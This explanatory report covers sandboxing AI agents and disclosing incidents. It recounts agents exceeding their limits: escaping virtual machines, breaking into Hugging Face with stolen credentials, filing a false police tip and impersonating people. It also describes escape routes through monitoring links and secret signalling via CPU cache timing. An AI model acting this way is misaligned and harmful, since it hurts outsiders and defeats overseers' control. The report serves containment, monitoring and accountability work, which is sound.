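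A Chinese account, 虎嗅网's *OpenAI造了个“假互联网”，两个被隔离的AI竟靠CPU缓存暗中传话* (2026), describes how the system works. OpenAI saves real web pages and indexes them so that models can search them. Each task's scope determines which tools, files and services an agent can use, and agents meant to cooperate share only designated resources. Programs run in a container, which restricts the files and processes visible to them. The container runs inside a lightweight virtual machine, so an agent that breaks out of the container is still confined to the virtual machine unless it escapes that too.

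OpenAI concedes that it can't yet disconnect training completely, because it needs some outside connections to run and monitor experiments, including links for performance measurements, logs and authentication. To test the setup, it gave teams of its strongest models the source code and configuration and had them attack it. According to 程, the models found ways to get limited internet access through nearly all of the remaining services. The monitoring links were therefore also possible escape routes, so adding monitoring can weaken isolation.

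Some of the attacking agents escaped from their virtual machines. Others passed signals between virtual machines on the same physical computer by slowing down or speeding up each other's access to its memory cache. In most of those tests the agents had hints about where to look or how to encode a message, as 虎嗅网 notes, and critics complained that OpenAI had given them all the tools. Giving the attacker every advantage is the right way to look for weaknesses in a barrier, but it does not measure how often an agent with an ordinary task would try anything similar.

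OpenAI fixed the flaws it found, sent corrections to several widely used open-source projects, and added monitoring for hidden signals. It said the agents had found no easy way to escape without its monitors detecting it. It still expects future models to find flaws it does not know about.

Anthropic also tightened its rules on October 9, when it suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations (Southern, 2026, *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests*; Constantin). Its August practices applied to hacking tests, but the false tip to the Philadelphia police had come from a model doing ordinary web tasks.

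The suspension has a drawback, because Anthropic's customers use Claude on the live web. If nobody tests how a model treats real sites before its release, customers and site owners will discover the problems. Anthropic could test a model on sites whose owners have agreed, with a person watching and approving every form. That would be slow, but it would cover the part of the job that a stored copy can't reproduce.

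### A design for twenty trading agents

Suppose 20 teams from universities and companies want to know whether agents from different makers keep their agreements, and whether cheating spreads. Each team enters one agent, and the agents trade and exchange messages for two weeks. The limits below are examples that a real operator would adjust after a short trial.

Each team gives the operator its agent's code and instructions, plus any memory files it has cleared of personal information, and the operator runs each agent on its own virtual machine. The teams might prefer to keep the agents on their own computers and connect them over the internet, as owners do on Moltbook, but this would expose each team's machines to messages from 19 agents it doesn't control. Some companies will refuse to hand over their code, so the agents may not represent the ones people will meet in business. The researchers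 also won't see agents doing real work for real owners.

The agents trade invented goods for play money through a simulated bank and message service. Nobody can lose savings, but the researchers won't learn how real banks respond to agents, and some agents may treat the market as a game.

The virtual machines have no internet access. A relay outside them holds the keys and connects only to the companies whose models the agents use, and the operator monitors it closely. The operator could remove this connection by running openly available models on its own hardware, but keeps it because the experiment would otherwise exclude the strongest models, which the teams most want to understand.

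The agents can also search 5,000 stored pages of price lists, product descriptions and trading rules. Because these pages are stored, the researchers can't study how agents react to breaking news. They could instead announce an invented shortage on the sixth day, and would then know exactly when each agent could have heard about it.

Several other restrictions are easier to set, though each of them also hides something.

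| Safeguard | Choice | What the researchers give up |
|---|---|---|
| Accounts | One for the bank and one for messages, with passwords that change daily | How agents look after passwords they have held for months |
| Messages | At most 200 per agent per day | How the market would cope with a flood of messages |
| Model costs | At most $15 per agent per day | What agents would do with much more time to think |
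| Solvable tasks | A scripted trader completes every kind of deal first, and agents can leave the market without penalty | How agents respond to impossible orders |
| Sealed network | A check every morning and after every restart | An uninterrupted two weeks |

With these limits, the agents can send at most 20 × 200 × 14 = 56,000 messages and spend at most 20 × $15 × 14 = $4,200. The message service also counts attempts it refuses, so the researchers will know if an agent tries to send 10,000 messages in a day, even though the other agents will receive only 200.

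Before the experiment starts, the operator has one of the strongest models spend a day trying to break out of the sandbox, which is placed inside a second sandbox for the test. The operator also puts each agent on a separate physical machine, which costs more but doesn't limit what the study can learn. Agents sharing hardware are unlikely to discover a hidden channel through it, but if they did, it would ruin a study of whether they make secret agreements.

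Each agent's instructions tell it to trade only with the other agents, and not to contact anyone outside the market or try to leave its machine. If a service breaks, the agent must report it and wait. The software repeats these rules at the start of every session. The reminders may make agents suspect they are in a test and so behave better than they would elsewhere. To find out how much the rules about honest trading affect behavior, the researchers could run a second market without them, but they should keep the rules against contacting outsiders and leaving the machine.

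Designing the monitor takes more thought than in a hacking test, because cheating is what the researchers want to observe. The monitor records lies, broken promises and price-fixing without interfering. It ends the run if an agent tries to get outside the testbed or to tamper with the bank, the message service or the monitor itself. The operator writes down these rules beforehand and decides how to handle doubtful cases. For example, if one agent offers another money to crash the message service, the run stops, even though the offer is also an interesting trade and the researchers won't find out whether the second agent would have accepted it.

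Someone has to be on call for all 336 hours with the authority to stop everything without asking permission. The day before the experiment starts, the staff practice shutting down every machine and cutting off the relay, and they don't start the experiment until they can do it in five minutes. The system also saves the state of the market every hour. After a false alarm, the researchers can go back to the last saved state and lose at most an hour of trading, so whoever is on call has less reason to hesitate.

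If the agents make no attempt to escape in the first two weeks, the operator might let them read one live price feed in the next run. Everything else should stay the same, so that the researchers can compare the two runs and judge whether the live data was worth the extra connection.

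## Telling affected people, authorities and the public

Isolation reduces the number of outsiders an experiment can affect, but operators still have to keep people informed. Before the experiment, they should make sure that anyone who deals with an agent can tell that it is an AI and who runs it. If an agent harms someone, they should tell that person quickly and privately. Afterwards, they should publish enough for other operators to avoid the same mistake. An operator can fulfil one of these duties and still fail at another. The UK AISI published a frank report a week after discovering that an agent had posed as several people, but the agent had carried no label identifying it as an AI while it was pressuring a volunteer programmer.

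### Labeling agents

A useful label identifies the operator as well as the AI. If it names only the model, people may blame the model's developer, as some blamed Anthropic for AI Village's emails. A label might read, "An AI agent wrote this message for a study that Maria Ruiz leads at Northfield College. Write to her at this address if you don't want to hear from it again." The recipient can then quickly decide whether to read on, and can contact someone who can stop the agent.

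The operator's mail software should add the label after the agent has finished writing, because the agent may leave it out or get it wrong if it has to write the label itself. Operators can also label agents that only visit websites. A browser sends a short description of itself with every request, and the operator can include a contact address in it for site owners who notice odd traffic.

Labels are least reliable during an attack, when people most need them. According to UK AISI, the agent that attacked the open-source project sent some of its traffic through Tor, a network that disguises where traffic comes from. Operators should therefore also keep a list of every account and internet address their agents use, so that they can recognize their own agents if a stranger reports an attack.

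Labeling AI accounts is not the same as getting people's consent, and it can change what an experiment measures. If the Zurich researchers had labeled their AI comments on Reddit, they would have measured how persuasive a known AI is, rather than an undisclosed one. If a study can't work with labels, its participants should agree beforehand to encounter unlabeled AI accounts and learn afterwards which accounts were AI.

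### How long affected people waited

The time before an affected person hears about an incident has two parts:

waiting time = time until the operator notices + time until the operator passes it on

The three operators that disclosed break-ins or attempted attacks in the summer of 2026 differed mostly in the first part.

| Operator | Agents acted against outsiders | Operator found out | Affected parties told | Public told |
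|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI (Hugging Face) | July 11–13 | July 20 | July 20 | July 21 |
| Anthropic (first three incidents) | From April | July 24 | From July 27 | July 30 |
| UK AISI | July 25–28 | July 28 | Before August 4 | August 4 |

The earliest of Anthropic's three incidents happened by the end of April, so the company took at least 85 days to notice it, and then three more days to tell anyone. A fourth incident happened in January, but Anthropic did not find it until August. The two organizations that Anthropic had managed to reach by July 30 had not detected anything, so they would probably never have known about the incidents if the company had not searched its records.

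OpenAI was slow to realize that it was the attacker. Hugging Face had already announced the breach on July 16, in its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), without knowing who was responsible. It had also reported the breach to law enforcement, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. On July 17, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether the breach had affected OpenAI's data.

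On July 19, an alert led OpenAI's staff to investigate strange activity on their network. They found Hugging Face credentials in files the agents had stored, and on July 20 they asked Hugging Face to revoke the credentials. Hugging Face had already replaced two of them because its attacker had used them. Willison (2026) points out in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* that this was how OpenAI discovered that the two companies were investigating the same incident.

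The table makes OpenAI's disclosure look somewhat faster than it was, because it covers only the main attack. According to OpenAI's technical report, published on August 26, agents in other training runs had used strangers' exposed Hugging Face credentials as early as May 13. That was more than two months before OpenAI told Hugging Face what its agents had done.

The Philadelphia police did not hear about the false murder tip of July 18 for about two months. They called the delay in detecting and reporting it "unacceptable", according to Fortune. They could not have known whether other tips on the same form were genuine until Anthropic had checked. In September, outsiders discovered that agents had been using a volunteer-run wiki. Operators therefore need a public address where strangers can report an agent, and someone to read the reports.

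### What to tell the people affected

Anthropic identified its first three incidents on a Friday and contacted the affected organizations on Monday. That is quick for a corporate investigation, but its models had taken working credentials, and a short message on Friday would have let the owners change them before the weekend. An operator can tell an organization which password an agent used before it understands why the agent broke in.

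Finding the right person can take longer. Anthropic was still trying to reach the third organization when it published its report, which did not name any of the three. Publishing then was reasonable because other companies could start checking their own tests and nobody could identify the victim from the text.

People other than the owner of a service often need to be told too. In its updates to the first public notice, OpenAI (2026) disclosed that agents had used four people's or organizations' accounts on four other services during the Hugging Face incident, and a few more in other tests. It promised to notify the owners of the services. The account holders also need to know, because their credentials are still public and another attacker could use them. AISI worked with GitHub to notify the individual users its agents had dealt with.

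If a student's agent guesses the password to a plant nursery's website overnight, the student should stop the agent, save its logs, and write to the nursery that morning from a personal account. The message should apologize in the student's own words and give the time of the break-in, the pages the agent opened, anything it copied or changed, and a phone number. It should also say whether the student still has the nursery's data and, if so, offer to delete it once the owner has seen what was taken.

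### What to publish and what to hold back

Other operators need to know how an agent got out, what it did, how long it went unnoticed, and which safeguards failed. Early accounts are often partly wrong. On July 21, OpenAI wrote that its models had broken into Hugging Face to get test solutions. On August 4, a multistate letter from the Iowa Attorney General (2026) repeated that the agents had been trying to steal an answer key. Three weeks later, METR concluded that they had mainly been trying to find out how the automatic scorer worked.

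This is a reason to mark early explanations as provisional, but a poor reason to publish nothing. AI executives were demanding more details within days of OpenAI's announcement. Fortune (2026) reported on July 24 that the company had promised a technical report without giving a date. OpenAI released the report 36 days after the first notice. Hugging Face's chief executive wanted OpenAI to publish the details of the attack for others to study, according to ITPro's *Hugging Face CEO calls for ‘radical transparency’ in wake of OpenAI attack*. An operator could publish the dates and basic facts first and say when the explanation will follow.

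A transcript lets outsiders check the operator's interpretation, which matters because Anthropic later withdrew its early claim about what its models had believed. Anthropic has published the transcript of the run in which Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package, but in July it held back the others to protect the organizations involved. METR's private report to OpenAI quoted more than 100 passages of the agents' reasoning, but OpenAI allowed only 30 in the public version, to protect its intellectual property. METR paraphrased some of the others and marked the paraphrases. Protecting a victim is a much better reason for withholding a passage than protecting a trade secret, and operators should say which reason applies.

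The victim should normally decide whether to be named publicly. Hugging Face named itself before OpenAI came forward, while OpenAI's report calls another affected company "Organization 1". An exception is when the victim's own customers are at risk and nobody has told them. At Hugging Face, the agents had accessed five customer datasets, according to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026).

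**Unpatched flaws.** An operator that learns of an unpatched flaw should tell the software's maker immediately and everyone else once a fix is available. On July 6, OpenAI told JFrog about one flaw in Artifactory, the JFrog program its agents had exploited. OpenAI's public notice of July 21 mentioned an unknown flaw but didn't name the product, which OpenAI identified a week later. By then JFrog's release notes listed eight flaws credited to OpenAI, according to Willison (2026), in *Anatomy of a Frontier Lab Agent Intrusion*. If OpenAI had named the product in its first notice, attackers would have known where to look while other companies were still running the faulty version.

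**Participants' messages.** An operator can ask people who volunteer for an experiment to agree in advance to have their messages published, but someone who merely answered an agent's email has not agreed to this. The operator can usually describe that person's reply in a sentence instead of quoting it, since anyone could search for an exact quotation and find who wrote it.

Operators should also publish how many incidents they have found. According to Xinhua, California alleges that OpenAI admitted to investigators that it had lost control of agents in testing more than 80 times, but had publicly disclosed only 27 cases. The other 50 or more may have been trivial, or the company may have counted differently for investigators and for the public. A one-line description of each incident, with the company's definition of "lost control", would let readers judge these explanations.

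### Outside investigators and their terms

An operator that investigates itself chooses which records to search and which questions to ask. OpenAI therefore let METR's three investigators work at its offices for six days over three visits between July 29 and August 16. They could answer seven agreed questions, including which models took part, what the agents' reasoning was and whether they hid their actions. They could not query the main model, because OpenAI had blocked access to it, even for its own researchers. OpenAI could also redact any non-public information other than the broad terms of the arrangement.

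METR took no payment but used about $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models. The transcripts were so long that the investigators had to use AI agents to read most of them. Those agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which had taken part in the attack. METR warns that the agents made errors and showed poor judgment.

Critics argued that the team was too small, the questions were too narrow, and nobody should call an investigation independent if the company under investigation can edit the result. METR itself acknowledges that it knew a harsh report might discourage companies from inviting investigators in future, and that this affected some judgment calls during drafting and redaction, though it stands by its conclusions.

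The criticism of the scope is fair. METR could not examine whether OpenAI's safeguards were adequate, whether the planned fixes would work, or whether the incident was part of a wider pattern. An outsider would most want those questions answered before trusting OpenAI to run the next test. The evidence on the agents' behavior is fairly strong, however. For the first two visits, OpenAI supplied about 285 transcripts, selected by searching for signs of the intrusion. After METR pointed out the gaps, OpenAI provided almost 1,200 for the third visit. The investigators traced a random sample of 100 messages from the agents' message board and concluded that the agents in their collection of transcripts accounted for well over 95% of the relevant activity there.

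According to The Decoder, METR acknowledges that a full investigation could take weeks or months, while a narrower one can establish basic facts sooner. Starting with a short investigation is sensible if a longer one follows. METR's agreement with Anthropic is closer to the longer kind. It runs for eight weeks and can be extended if both sides agree. METR can see transcripts from outside the period of the incidents, and employees may share confidential information with it. AISI also plans a review by METR. Relying this heavily on one organization means that anything METR tends to overlook could be missed in every investigation.

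In October and November 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI went further and gave outside evaluators ongoing internal access. In *An update on independent evaluators*, Anthropic announced that six METR staff would have access similar to an employee's. Anthropic can't veto their reports but can require narrow redactions. OpenAI followed with *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, which covers METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. These organizations work within an agreed scope and publish independently, though OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask them to delay publication.

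With standing access, investigators don't have to negotiate terms during a crisis, and they may notice problems before an outsider gets hurt. Anthropic compares its assessors to the examiners whom regulators place inside large banks, but a bank can't choose its examiners or decline to renew their contract. A university group or a hobbyist doesn't need anything this elaborate. They could give the complete logs to a knowledgeable person from another institution, let that person choose the questions, and agree beforehand to publish the answers.

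### What the reporting laws cover

The California Legislature's *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025), or SB 53, has been in force since January 2026. It requires developers of the most powerful models to report a "critical safety incident" to the Governor's Office of Emergency Services, rather than to the public, within 15 days of discovering it.

California's AI law did not require OpenAI to report the attack on Hugging Face. According to KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law*, it covers only incidents that kill or injure someone or cause catastrophic harm, and it excludes the kind of safety evaluation OpenAI was running. Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote the law, told KQED that he still considers it strong but that the work is not finished. The exclusion makes little sense once an agent is on somebody else's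 server, though it makes some sense for a test that stays in its sandbox, because evaluators provoke bad behavior on purpose and would otherwise have to report it constantly.

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on January 1, 2027, and gives large developers only 72 hours to report an incident. The act applies to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue and sets fines of up to $1 million for a first violation, according to *New York RAISE Act*, a November 2026 article in The Paypers. A shorter deadline that also starts only when the developer discovers the incident would have made little difference to the organizations that Anthropic's models broke into, because months had passed before Anthropic discovered the break-ins.

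Neither law is likely to reach the people who run most agent testbeds. According to a California Assembly analysis, SB 53 is aimed at developers that use an extraordinary amount of computing power. A university group that connects a rented model to an email account has not developed a model, and neither has a nonprofit like Sage or the anonymous owner of MJ Rathbun. Universities may have their own rules on reporting security incidents, and an ethics board that approved a study will normally expect to hear if the study harmed someone, but a hobbyist has no such rules or board.

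The law can require more disclosure from the victim than from the agent's operator. KQED points out that California requires hacked companies to disclose data breaches, but that no comparable public disclosure rule applied to companies whose models do the hacking. A small business could therefore have to tell all its customers about a break-in while the operator stays anonymous.

### California's lawsuit

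OpenAI faces legal trouble over the attack even though SB 53 did not require the company to report it. Alabama demanded information from OpenAI in August (Alabama Attorney General, *Attorney General Marshall Launches Investigation Into OpenAI and Sam Altman*, 2026). California served a subpoena on September 30 and sued on November 16.

The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* relies on two general laws, one against unfair business practices and one against public nuisances. The state argues that the attack was foreseeable because OpenAI knew its models were dangerous and tested them in a flawed environment without proper oversight. It also argues that OpenAI misled the public by promising strict controls and constant monitoring. The state accuses the company of answering its subpoenas with little more than public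 information, blog posts and redacted messages.

OpenAI's spokesperson called California's suit an attempt to single out one company over a problem that every major AI lab has identified (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*). The company also points to its technical report, the outside investigation and its notices to affected organizations (Smalley, 2026, *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents*). The court has not decided the case.

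California is seeking a penalty of $2,500 per violation from each of the two defendants. If the court counted only the 80 admitted losses of control, the total would be 80 × 2 × $2,500 = $400,000, which OpenAI could easily afford. But a court might count violations differently, for instance by the number of people a misleading statement reached. The state also wants OpenAI to give up profits from the alleged practices and change how it works, which could cost far more.

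The part about promises is also relevant to smaller operators. One of the defendants is the nonprofit OpenAI Foundation, so California evidently does not think that nonprofit status rules out such a claim. A university lab that advertises a "fully isolated" testbed without checking it might face a similar accusation, though a state is less likely to pursue it. The law on business practices does not apply well to hobbyists.

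### When an agent breaks into someone's computer

Criminal liability for a break-in depends heavily on the experimenter's intent. KQED asked Hamza Chaudhry of the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that rates AI companies on safety, to imagine that a foreign state had deliberately done what OpenAI's agents did. He thought the state would probably have violated the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main US law against breaking into computers.

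Under the same act, prosecutors had to prove only that Robert Tappan Morris meant his worm to enter other people's computers without authorization. An operator who believed an agent was in a sealed sandbox would not have had that intention, so the same charge would probably be hard to prove.

Someone who tells an agent to look for weaknesses in a stranger's website is much closer to Morris, even if the agent chooses the method. The same is true of an operator who learns that an agent has broken in and lets it continue because the results are interesting. Other countries have their own computer-crime laws, and an agent can reach a foreign server as easily as a local one.

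A victim who sues for negligence has to prove that the operator failed to take reasonable care and that this caused the loss, but not that the operator intended harm. This applies to students as well as companies, although a student may have no money to pay. An ignored alert or a skipped network check could be important evidence, so lawyers may advise operators to say as little as possible after an incident. Operators can still tell the victim the same day which passwords to change, without discussing fault.
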